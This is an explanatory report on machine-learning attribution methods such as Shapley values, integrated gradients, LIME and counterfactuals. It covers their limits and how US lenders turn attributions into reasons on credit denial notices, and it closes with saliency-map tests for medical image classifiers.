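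Integrated gradients satisfy completeness and give identical attributions for two networks that compute the same function, even if the networks are built differently. The 2017 paper claimed that the method was the only one with a certain set of properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples, and proves four narrower uniqueness results, each for a stated class of methods. Sarpong and Commey point out that such results still assume a class of methods, so an auditor can't cite them as proof that the method is free of assumptions.

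The baseline matters as much here as the reference population does for Shapley values. Researchers often use an all-black picture as the baseline for images. A credit record of all zeros might describe someone with no income, debts or accounts, which is an unusual point of comparison for an applicant. One variant averages over baselines drawn from real data, and others bend the path between the two records. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists many of these variants and adds one that changes how the slopes are weighted, so the method is still far from settled. Readers of an audit report need to know the baseline and path to repeat an integrated gradients calculation.

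### What a counterfactual test shows instead

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed that institutions explain a decision by describing what would have changed it. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. Such an explanation reports the result of a counterfactual test in a form the applicant can use.

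The credit model has two such explanations. The applicant would score −0.5 without high credit use and 0 without the missed payment. Both scores are below the cut-off, so removing either problem would reverse the refusal. This is probably more useful to the applicant than the contributions of 2.5 and 2.0, because their ranking suggests that credit use is the problem to fix, when fixing either would be enough.

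The counterfactual answer also depends on the cut-off. If the lender refused everyone scoring above −0.25, removing the missed payment would no longer be enough to get the loan, but removing high credit use still would. With a cut-off of −1, the applicant would have to remove both. The Shapley values would be 2.5 and 2.0 in every case, because they divide up the score rather than the decision.

Credit use can be decisive even when its contribution is zero. Measured against the reference applicant with high credit use, it contributes nothing, but removing it still reverses the refusal.

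Ideally, a counterfactual makes the smallest change that produces the desired result, but someone has to define "smallest". There is no obvious way to compare £15,000 of extra income with one fewer missed payment. Wachter and colleagues leave the measure open and suggest giving people several varied counterfactuals, chosen with regard to which circumstances those people can change. A counterfactual in their scheme can also change several inputs at once, such as raising income along with the career change that would make the raise realistic. A short list of counterfactuals is easy to act on, but the institution chooses what goes on it, and applicants cannot tell which other routes to approval it left out.

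### Inputs that carry the same information

The credit model has only one measure of credit use. Real credit files often have many, such as the share of credit in use today and its average over six months. Suppose the lender replaces u with two nearly identical inputs, u₁ and u₂, and gives each of them half the weight:

score = −2 + u₁ + u₂ + 1.5d + 0.5u₁d + 0.5u₂d

Anyone whose two figures agree gets the same score as before. Compared with someone who has neither problem, each measure of credit use now contributes 1.25, and the missed payment still contributes 2.0. The missed payment is now the main reason, although the lender treats these applicants the same as before. If training had put all the weight on u₁, u₁ would contribute 2.5, the other measure 0 and the missed payment 2.0, so credit use would again be the main reason.

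Adding the two measures together before ranking the reasons fixes this case. FinRegLab reports that some lenders use Owen values, a version of Shapley values that treats related inputs as a group. Someone has to decide which inputs belong together, and that decision can determine which reason ranks first.

Correlated inputs cause a further problem. To calculate v(S) when S contains only u₁, the auditor needs the score of someone with the applicant's value for u₁ and some other value for u₂. There are two common ways to choose that other value:

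- Interventional values draw the missing inputs from the reference population, whatever the known inputs are: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- Conditional values average only over people who match the applicant on the known inputs: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Interventional and conditional Shapley values agree if the inputs are independent. Otherwise, they can differ on whether an input the model ignores gets any credit. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) illustrates this with a model whose output is its first input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Suppose each input is 1 for half the population, and the two inputs match for 90% of people. For a person with both inputs equal to 1, the interventional values are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The conditional values are 0.3 and 0.2, because x₂ helps predict x₁, even though changing x₂ would never change the output.

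The same thing happened with real data when Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years for 25,535 participants in a US health survey. They gave the model waist circumference and three other inputs but left out body mass index. Body mass index still looked important under conditional values because it is correlated with inputs the model used.

This could help an auditor look for proxies. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders refused credit by neighbourhood and so in effect by race. If an auditor adds race to the calculation and race receives a large conditional value, the model's scores vary with race even though race is not an input. That is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show which inputs carry the information about race.

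Interventional values assign nothing to inputs the model does not use, but computing them requires the model to score combinations of inputs that rarely occur, such as high credit use today with a low six-month average. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots the records used in such a calculation and shows that some lie well outside the training data. The model was not trained on records like these, so part of the attribution can come from unreliable scores.

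Chen and colleagues recommend interventional values for explaining a particular lender's model and conditional values for studying relationships in the data. In their lending test, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's inputs by both methods. They then replaced up to ten inputs with their population averages, starting with the highest ranked. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further under the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model an input's interventional value equals the change in the score from setting it to the average. In a separate simulation, 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, and conditional values identified more of those 40 than interventional values did. The argument for using interventional values to explain a refusal of credit is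 strong even without the lending test, because an applicant shouldn't receive a reason that the model never used.

Neither choice keeps the ranking stable when the model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can match each trained model, stay the same after retraining, and order every pair of inputs. If retraining can produce equally good models that rely on opposite members of a pair, a ranking that matches each model has to reverse their order from one model to the next. Their example is a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio. Across 20 training runs that differ only in their random starting point, income might rank higher in about half. They found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

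They recommend averaging each input's attribution over at least 25 retrained models and ranking the inputs by these averages. This reduced reversals to below 1%, but it leaves interchangeable inputs tied. The method works well for a researcher who wants to know which inputs matter in general. It is less suitable for explaining a refusal, because only one model scored the applicant and the average may not match any of the retrained models. The theorem also concerns an input's average importance across many people, not its contribution for one applicant. A lender whose stated reasons change after retraining hasn't necessarily made a mistake, but it can't present those reasons as stable facts about the applicant.

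### Disagreement in practice

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

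The data scientists were concerned when explanations differed in their top inputs, in the order of those inputs, or in whether each input raised or lowered the score. They did not expect the numbers to match, since different methods use different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned these three concerns into measures. For example, "feature agreement" is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five that share three inputs score 0.6. They compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement across types of model and data.

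In a follow-up survey, the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. The sample was small, and practice may have improved since 2022. But the finding is worrying for anyone who relies on an audit, because an auditor who runs six methods and reports one has a lot of control over the result.

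Methods sometimes disagree because they measure different things. LIME fits a simple surrogate model to the audited model's outputs on slightly altered copies of the record, so it describes how the model treats records similar to the applicant's. SHAP compares the applicant with a reference population that may be very different. In the credit model, changing the reference from someone with neither problem to someone with high credit use reverses the ranking, and both calculations are correct. An auditor can avoid this kind of conflict by choosing the question and the reference before running any method.

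*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. Data scientists would then less often have to choose between conflicting explanations, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model. Two methods that use the same unsuitable baseline could easily give the same misleading answer.

### What the impossibility results rule out

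An attribution can be no better than guessing as a guide to what would happen if an input changed, though people often read it that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is linear in this sense if, in a model that adds up a separate effect for each input, an input's contribution depends only on its own effect.

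An input can have the same contribution in two models even if changing it would move their scores in opposite directions. Suppose credit use is the only input, and an applicant uses 60% of their credit while the reference applicant uses 20%. In model A, the score rises steadily from 0 at 20% to 1 at 60% and keeps rising. In model B, it rises from 0 at 20% to 2 at 50%, then falls to 1 at 60% and keeps falling. Completeness requires a contribution of 1 in both models because the two applicants' scores differ by 1. But if the applicant cuts their credit use to 55%, their score falls in model A and rises in model B.

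The theorem generalises this example. Choose any two patterns for how the output might respond as one input varies near the person's record, such as rising and falling. Suppose a user tries to tell them apart from the attribution alone. Let the test's specificity be its lowest probability of correctly reporting "rising" for any model that rises, and its sensitivity the lowest probability of correctly reporting "falling" for any model that falls. Then:

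specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip reaches this limit by scoring 0.5 on both. The theorem assumes that the reference population includes values of the input outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the person with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks are.

This worst-case result shows that an auditor who has only the attribution can't rule out that a given bank's model behaves like model B. It does not show that the model does behave that way, or that every attribution misleads. Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe the theorem as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, since Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also doesn't undermine claims about contribution. In models A and B, credit use does account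 for the whole gap between the applicant and the reference.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the problem occurs in networks not designed to be difficult. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables (one on credit approval) and three of images. For sampled records, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether attributions could predict which way the output moved or whether it moved much at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, probably because they describe the model's behaviour near the record. On images, every method was close to chance.

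The networks and tables were small, so the experiments don't establish an error rate for commercial models, but they do suggest that the theorem matters in practice. An auditor can still rely on attributions to describe a model's local behaviour if the model is linear, and on the gradient if the change in the inputs is small enough.

For anything else, querying the model directly is safer. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many queries this takes if the output can't change faster than a known rate. Suppose a 5% change in an input can move the output by at most 5%, and the auditor wants to detect an effect of at least 1%. By their formula, five random queries have about a 92% chance of detecting such an effect from a single input. For ten inputs changed together, a 90% chance takes about 20,000 queries. The auditor of a real network may not know the maximum rate of change, and without it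 a run of negative results is weaker evidence that there is no such effect. Still, an auditor with black-box access can test a few suspicious inputs this way with fairly few queries.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the result to people who receive explanations but can't query the model. To determine what a person learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself, they start with all the models that the person considers possible and that give the observed prediction. They then remove those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models allow fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of other people.

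By this definition, SHAP explanations are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the person knows that the depth is limited. Gradients are uninformative for smooth functions in general, but informative if there is a known limit on how large the slopes are and how fast they change. No finite number of extra explanations helps, because a flexible enough model can fit them all and still do anything on other inputs.

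Counterfactuals have the same weakness unless they are the closest possible ones. If a lender could guarantee that no smaller change would reverse a refusal, the applicant would know that anyone whose record is closer to theirs than the counterfactual would also be refused. The search programs that lenders and others would use in practice don't guarantee this. They find a nearby record with a different outcome, which on its own shows the decision only for that record.

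This standard is demanding because it counts only what a person can exclude with certainty. An explanation might still make some models much less likely, a question Günther and colleagues leave to future research. Their results cover only tabular data. The results matter most for a refused applicant, who has one letter and no access to the model. An auditor can query the model and ask the developer for the missing information, such as the depth of the trees or a limit on how quickly the score can change.

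### Models that people can read

If explanations of complex models are this fragile, hospitals and lenders could use simpler models instead. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should build readable models for high-stakes decisions rather than explain black-box ones. An explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs, because one that always matched the model would be the model itself. Readable models include short scorecards, shallow decision trees and additive models, which use a separate curve for each input and add up the curves' values.

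Reading an additive model directly reveals more than an attribution does. According to Günther and colleagues, an input's interventional Shapley value in such a model is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height. This summary is faithful but gives only one point on the curve. If the lender publishes the curves, an applicant can read off the effect of any change. The impossibility results then no longer matter, because nobody has to infer the model from its explanations.

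In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam agreed that post hoc explanations could not justify decisions about individual patients, but they recommended thoroughly validating the model's performance instead of requiring explainability. Their recommendation makes sense for a scan classifier, since a single pixel means nothing on its own and a readable model is hard to build. But validation measures accuracy, and two equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. Validation also doesn't provide the reasons that US lenders must give borrowers they refuse.

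The usual defence of complex models is that they are more accurate, which Krishna and colleagues give as the reason for the interest in post hoc explanations. Rudin argued that for tables of meaningful inputs, the gap in accuracy is often small or absent. The Rashomon effect supports her, because if many different models fit the data equally well, some of them may be simple. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues built a readable additive model of deaths from pneumonia that was about as accurate as less readable alternatives. The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, apparently because hospitals treated them more intensively. Doctors could see this pattern in the model and remove it before anyone relied on it.

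One dataset can't establish how much accuracy a lender would lose by choosing a readable machine-learning model over an opaque one. FinRegLab expects machine learning to predict default considerably better than traditional scoring, but that comparison doesn't measure the difference between readable and opaque machine-learning models. Some lenders already restrict their models to keep them interpretable, while others accept more complexity and rely on post hoc explanation methods.

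How much accuracy a model loses depends on the restriction. FinRegLab gives the example of total credit, where both very low and very high amounts can indicate risk. Requiring risk to move in only one direction as credit increases would make the reasons easier to state, but the model would misjudge people at one end of the range. In the two-input credit model, dropping the interaction term would reduce the predicted chance of default for an applicant with both problems from 92% to 82%. If 92% was right, the model would be less accurate, but the lender would still refuse the same people. A lender can measure the effect on its own portfolio by training restricted and unrestricted models on the same loans, then comparing their errors and decisions on loans kept out of training.

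People can disagree about the reasons for a decision even when they can read the whole model. The two-input credit model fits on one line, and anyone can check its arithmetic. But whether high credit use or the missed payment was the main reason for the refusal depends on which group the lender compares the applicant with, and it has to choose that group before it can write the letter.

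## How lenders turn attributions into reasons for denial

In the United States, the letter explaining a denial is called an adverse action notice, and federal law sets minimum standards for its contents. A lender that uses a neural network must reduce hundreds of small contributions to about four reasons in plain English. How it does this can change which reasons the applicant reads, even if the attribution is perfectly faithful to the model.

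### What the law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give applicants the "principal reasons" for an adverse action. Adverse actions include refusing credit on the terms requested, closing an account or worsening its terms, and turning down a request for a higher limit. The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties when a lender relies on a credit report or on information from another third party. If a credit score contributed to the decision, the lender must also disclose the key factors that lowered the score. Someone refused credit because of their rental history therefore has different rights depending on how the lender obtained the record, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

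The reasons for a denial must be specific and must accurately describe the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". As FinRegLab explains, a lender can't just tell applicants that they fell short of its internal standards or that their credit score was too low. A lender must include a principal reason even if the applicant can't change it, as with a past bankruptcy, or if its connection with repayment isn't obvious. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor mattered. For example, it can give "length of residence", one of the sample reasons in Regulation B, without adding that the applicant's was too short. Regulators discourage lists of more than four reasons, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is a key factor.

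Neither statute prescribes a method for finding the principal reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable methods and allows any other that gives "substantially similar results". In both, the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. The first uses the average for people who scored at or just above the minimum for approval, and the second uses the average for all applicants. Both methods are easy to apply to a scorecard that awards points for each factor separately. A neural network awards no such points, so the lender first has to compute each factor's contribution.

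Some reasons for denial don't come from the model. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, the denial notice must list the bankruptcy, whatever the model's score was.

### From the model to the notice

FinRegLab's 2026 framework describes how lenders produce these notices with machine-learning models. It grew out of discussions among banks in a working group convened under an OCC project, and mostly reflects the experience of large banks that build their own models. The framework has no legal force, and the banks that took part don't necessarily endorse every technique in it.

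#### Choosing an explanation method

The lender first picks an explanation method that suits its model, often a version of SHAP for decision trees or integrated gradients for neural networks.

Some companies used to train a second, simpler model, usually a linear regression, to predict the original model's outputs, and then take the reasons for denial from the simpler model. FinRegLab reports wide agreement that these surrogate models are not accurate enough, and says lenders should not use them for adverse action notices.

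A surrogate can match most of a model's decisions and still give the wrong reasons. Suppose a neural network adds 2 to the log-odds of default for applicants who use 0% or 100% of their credit, and less towards the middle, down to nothing at 50%. If this curve is symmetrical and applicants are spread evenly along it, the best-fitting straight line is flat, so a linear surrogate gives credit use a weight of zero. An applicant refused mainly for using all of their credit would then get a notice that doesn't mention it. If other inputs decide most applications, the surrogate will still agree with the network nearly all the time, so a lender can't use a high rate of agreement to show that the reasons in its notices are correct.

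LIME avoids the flat line in the example because it fits a separate surrogate around each applicant, and the curve slopes near 100%. The surrogate can still be inaccurate if the score bends sharply near the applicant or depends on combinations of inputs.

#### Choosing whom to compare the applicant with

Next, the lender chooses a reference population. By default, many SHAP tools use a random sample of the data used to build the model. Many lenders use approved applicants instead, because the notice is supposed to explain why this person was refused when others were not. Others compare the applicant with everyone who applied. Still others identify where the applicant fell furthest short of the highest score the model can give. This last benchmark is practical because it stays the same when the lender moves its cut-off in response to the economy or its competitors.

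#### Grouping inputs into reasons

The lender then computes a contribution for each input, adds up the contributions of related inputs, and assigns each group a reason code, which is a standard phrase for the notice. FinRegLab gives the example of an applicant with these eight largest contributions:

| Input | Contribution | Reason on the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments on bank cards, last 30 days | 0.20 | Recent missed card payments |
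| Missed payments on store cards, last 30 days | 0.20 | Recent missed card payments |
| Missed payments on bank cards, last 90 days | 0.15 | Recent missed card payments |
| Missed payments on store cards, last 90 days | 0.15 | Recent missed card payments |
| Share of credit in use today | 0.10 | Credit use too high |
| Average share in use, last six months | 0.10 | Credit use too high |
| Total unsecured debt | 0.10 | Unsecured balances too high |
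| Bankruptcy in the last five years | 0.10 | Recent bankruptcy |

Without grouping, all four reasons on the notice would be about missed card payments. A single late payment can easily cause this, because it counts towards the totals for the last 30 days, the last 90 days and the last year. With grouping, missed payments contribute 0.7, credit use 0.2, and unsecured debt and the bankruptcy 0.1 each, so the applicant learns about four different problems. Adding up the figures is valid for Shapley values, but not for every explanation method.

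The choice of groups also affects which reasons fit on the notice. If the lender had separate codes for bank cards and store cards, each would contribute 0.35. Credit use would come third, and unsecured debt and the bankruptcy would tie for the last of four places. One of them would be left off the notice, although neither the applicant nor the model had changed. Grouping can hide a factor completely. If one measure of credit use adds 0.3 to the log-odds and another subtracts 0.3, the group's total is zero.

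FinRegLab suggests that lenders start grouping inputs into reasons by looking at how the developers built the inputs. An applicant's average, highest and lowest card balances describe the same thing, so they can share a reason code. Some lenders then look for strongly correlated inputs, but correlation alone doesn't justify a group. Income and debt may be correlated, for example, but an applicant would have to go to a different organisation to correct an error in each. Almost every input should belong to only one reason, or the lender would count it twice.

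The wording of a reason involves a similar compromise. If a notice said "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans", someone who had never missed a mortgage payment would spot the error at once. But someone who was behind on their mortgage might respond by paying it ahead of their other debts, even though serious delinquency on those would hurt their score just as much. Some lenders therefore prefer "recent delinquencies on credit accounts", which is better financial advice but makes errors harder to find. Few lenders test the wording on customers.

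#### Checking the direction

The law doesn't require lenders to say whether a value was too high or too low, but if they do, as in "credit use too high", they must be right. A positive contribution isn't enough to establish which it was. In the network with the U-shaped curve, credit use adds risk both for someone who uses 2% of their credit and for someone who uses 98%, so "too high" would be false for the first person.

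Lenders look for such curves with a partial dependence plot, which shows how the model's average prediction changes as one input varies. FinRegLab recommends drawing the plot from real applicants' records. But an average can hide opposite patterns. If more credit lines raise the predicted risk for half of applicants and lower it equally for the other half, the plot is flat. An individual conditional expectation plot avoids this by drawing a separate line for each applicant.

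A lender that finds a U-shape can force the model to let the input move risk in only one direction, which makes the model somewhat less accurate if the U-shape is real. It can also leave the direction out of the notice, or write two codes and give each applicant the one that applies. The last option gives the applicant the most information, but the lender must make sure its software picks the right code for each person. It can check this for any one applicant by rerunning the model with slightly more and slightly less credit use.

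#### Validating and monitoring the reasons

FinRegLab describes a way to test the whole process on a sample of refused applicants. For each reason on an applicant's notice, the lender replaces all the inputs in that group with those of an applicant chosen at random from the best in the sample. It then scores the altered record. The score should improve, and the reason should move down the list. In the example above, replacing the missed payments with a clean record removes that reason, and credit use becomes the first reason on the new notice. The lender repeats the test with several good applicants and averages the results. It also tests reasons left off the notice, to see whether replacing their inputs would improve the score more than replacing those of the listed reasons.

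This test can catch a reason code attached to the wrong input, a reversed sign or an unfaithful explanation method. But if the lender uses interventional Shapley values and draws its replacements from the same people it used as the reference population, the test partly repeats the original calculation. For example, in the two-input credit model, with an applicant who has neither problem as the reference, removing high credit use lowers the score by 3, which is one of the two figures averaged to get credit use's Shapley value of 2.5. A pass is good evidence that the software works as intended, but it can't show that the lender chose a sensible reference population.

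The altered record may also describe someone who couldn't exist. Replacing a whole group at once keeps the inputs within that group consistent with one another, but not with the rest of the record. For instance, if total debt and the ratio of debt to income belong to different groups, the test can change one without changing the other. FinRegLab accepts that the method doesn't provide perfect ground truth.

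Once the system is in use, some lenders check whether they give similar applicants similar reasons for denial, and whether the mix of reasons changes over time. A sudden rise in denials for short credit history might mean the model has a fault, or just that a marketing campaign has attracted younger applicants. Complaints can also reveal errors, but only if applicants understand the notice well enough to see that it is wrong.

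### How well the explanation tools performed

Much of the public evidence about these tools comes from a study that FinRegLab and two Stanford economists first published in 2022. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested commercial and open-source tools on the same credit models. FinRegLab's 2026 framework still relies on the results, although the tools may have changed in the more than three years since.

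The researchers used credit bureau records of people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. They trained four models on about 313,000 records to predict serious delinquency or default within 24 months. The two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, each had 44 inputs. The two complex models, a larger neural network and a collection of decision trees built with the program XGBoost, each had 652. The complex models were more accurate, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.87, compared with 0.80 and 0.82 for the simple ones.

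Seven companies took part in the project, and five completed the task most relevant to adverse action notices. The researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME, for nine tools in all. Each tool had to identify the four inputs that did most to cause each of 3,000 refusals. An applicant counted as refused if the XGBoost model predicted a chance of default above 10%.

Nobody knew the true reasons for these refusals, so Blattner and Spiess devised two indirect tests of fidelity, their term for how reliably a tool identifies the inputs that matter. In the first, they looked for another applicant whose values for the four named inputs were closest to the refused applicant's. If those inputs explained the refusal, the model should usually refuse the second applicant too. In the second, they changed the four inputs in a favourable direction and measured how far the predicted chance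 of default fell. For comparison, they ran both tests on four inputs chosen at random.

| Who or what chose the four inputs | Model | Similar applicants approved | Change in predicted chance of default | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values (4 tools) | Complex | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME (3 tools) | Complex | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Random choice | Complex | 33% | 0 points | 2% |
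| SHAP, largest positive values (4 tools) | Logistic regression | 9% | −7 points | 9% |
| LIME (3 tools) | Logistic regression | 18% | −12 points | 16% |
| Random choice | Logistic regression | 27% | +1 point | 2% |

On the complex models, the four SHAP tools in the table did well on both tests, while LIME was little better than chance. On average, "improving" the inputs LIME named even made applicants look slightly riskier. On the logistic regression, LIME did worse than SHAP on the first test but better on the second. This fits how LIME works, since it approximates a model with straight lines and logistic regression is linear in log-odds. A lender that tested LIME on its old logistic regression could easily have concluded that the tool was safe to use on a new, complex model.

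The other two SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their contributions and ignored the sign. When these tools chose the inputs, the complex models approved 15% to 24% of similar applicants, compared with 3% to 6% for the tools that used only positive contributions. This is probably because a ranking by size can list a long credit history among the reasons for refusal even when it counts strongly in the applicant's favour. The ranking method mattered more here than which company supplied the tool, and the open-source versions did about as well as the commercial ones.

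A tool can pass the first test by naming inputs that the model does not use. Someone who matches a refused applicant on those inputs may also have similar values for the inputs the model does use, and so be refused too. The second test avoids this problem because changing an unused input has no effect on the score. Blattner and Spiess also changed the four inputs most closely correlated with the named ones. For all four of the better SHAP tools, the named inputs moved the complex models' predictions more than the correlated inputs did. The inputs named by LIME did so only 56% of the time.

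Changing the four inputs chosen by even the best tool reversed only 15% of refusals by the complex models. Many of the applicants were far above the 10% threshold, and any four of the 652 inputs are unlikely to have much effect alone. The researchers also asked companies to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. Some companies used trial and error, and others ran search programs or looked for groups of approved applicants whose records seemed achievable. For the complex models, the suggested changes often didn't lead to approval unless they were very numerous or impractically large. A notice can therefore state the reasons for a refusal accurately but give the applicant little help in getting approved.

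Tools that did well on the tests also tended to agree with each other. On the complex models, any two of the four better SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four inputs, and any two LIME tools shared 0.3. Sorting the inputs into 14 categories, such as loan balances or severe delinquency, raised the SHAP figure to 2.3. Blattner and Spiess infer that much of the disagreement came from tools choosing different inputs that carry similar information. This is plausible, but coarse categories produce agreement whether or not the tools are any good. When the researchers sorted inputs into just four types of loan product, the average overlap among all nine tools rose from 0.7 to 3.5, though the sorting did not make LIME's choices any more faithful.

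The study has other limits. The bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs from the companies, so the researchers couldn't test the conversion of inputs into the reason codes applicants see. Their models were also much less refined than a bank's would be. And because they concealed which company made each tool, a lender can learn what kind of tool to look for but not which product to buy.

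### Which guidance is still in force

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, once gave lenders more guidance on complex models. In Circular 2022-03, it reminded them that they had to "validate the accuracy" of their methods for producing reasons, particularly if those methods only approximated the model, but it didn't say how. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2024) said that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons were inaccurate or not specific enough.

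The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The second circular's page, the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), now carries only a notice that the content is in the archive. The withdrawal may not be permanent. The agency said it would keep reviewing the documents and would not enforce or rely on them in the meantime, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*.

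The duties have not changed. The circulars only interpreted the law, and the National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025), noted that the statutes, regulations and official interpretations all remained as they were. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but none of the main changes listed in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) concerns the reasons for a refusal. A lender still breaks the rules if it picks the nearest phrase from the checklist when that wasn't the real reason, because the surviving guidance on Regulation B also forbids this.

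The CFPB no longer explicitly states that lenders must validate their explanation methods, so an auditor can no longer cite a circular against a lender that skipped this step. The auditor can still argue that a lender with an untested method has no basis for believing that its reasons are accurate, but would probably need to find notices that were wrong to show a violation. An auditor could reasonably start with the substitution test and a sample of past refusals.

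The CFPB's sample list of reasons for denial is decades old and gives little help with newer kinds of data, such as patterns in bank account transactions. Some lenders have asked the CFPB for a longer list that covers such data. Others oppose standard wording because they want to stay free to try new inputs.

### Why two compliant lenders can give different reasons

A validated notice supports a contribution claim. It shows that, for a particular model version and reference population, the listed groups of inputs worsened the applicant's score the most, and that better values for them would have improved it. It doesn't show that the improvement would have been enough for approval, or that those factors actually make the applicant more likely to default.

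Because the claim depends on the reference population, lenders can disagree about the reasons even when they agree on the score. Suppose three lenders use the same scorecard, on which higher scores mean lower risk, and refuse anyone who scores below 270. An applicant scores 200. The first lender compares the applicant with people who barely passed, the second with all applicants, and the third with the maximum score. The table shows how many points the applicant falls short on each factor.

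| Factor | Applicant's points | Short of those who just passed | Short of all applicants | Short of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 60 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Credit use | 50 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Length of history | 30 | 10 | 15 | 60 |
| Recent applications | 40 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Mix of accounts | 20 | 5 | 10 | 50 |

Each lender puts a different reason first: missed payments, credit use and length of history. There is room for only four reasons, so the first lender leaves out the mix of accounts, and the other two leave out recent applications. The first two lenders use the benchmarks in the official commentary, so both notices comply, though an applicant who compared them might well suspect that one was wrong.

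The third lender's method is harder to defend because its benchmark isn't one of the two in the commentary. The lender has to show that its results are substantially similar, which would be hard for this applicant. Comparing people with the maximum favours factors worth a lot of points. Length of history comes first here largely because the scorecard awards up to 90 points for it, and even the average applicant gets only half of them.

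Lenders seldom use the same scorecard, and using different models makes their reasons for denial differ even more. Blattner and Spiess compared the reasons that the same tool produced for the same applicant under different models. Even with the better SHAP tools, the reasons for the larger neural network and the XGBoost model had only 30% of their inputs in common, and no other pair of models had more.

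An auditor who finds that denial notices from two lenders conflict should ask each lender for its model version, its reference population and the table that converts inputs into reason codes. The auditor can then recalculate the reasons and see whether the conflict comes from a legitimate choice or a mistake.

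## Altering medical images to see what a model relies on

When an attribution ranks a lending model's input "share of credit in use" first, someone can turn that into a reason because the input has a name. An image classifier's inputs are pixel values, which have no fixed meaning, since the same pixel may show lung in one X-ray and rib in the next. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 150,528 of these values. Changing one pixel hardly ever affects the output, and blacking out a large block creates a picture unlike anything in the training data. To test whether a classifier relies on an enlarged heart, an auditor has to change thousands of pixels together while keeping the X-ray realistic.

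### Saliency maps and the tests that exposed their limits

In the older approach, the auditor computes an attribution for every pixel of the unaltered image and displays the results as a coloured overlay, called a saliency map or heatmap. The simplest map shows the gradient, which is the slope of the model's score with respect to each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of the image with random noise added. Researchers also make maps from integrated gradients, a method that some lenders use. Guided backpropagation discards negative slopes while working back through the network, and GradCAM uses the network's last image-processing layer to produce a coarser map.

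Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains the network should change. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

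Gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. The maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for and against the prediction, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible. A radiologist who saw a neat outline of the heart and lungs could easily find the map convincing even if the network had learned nothing.

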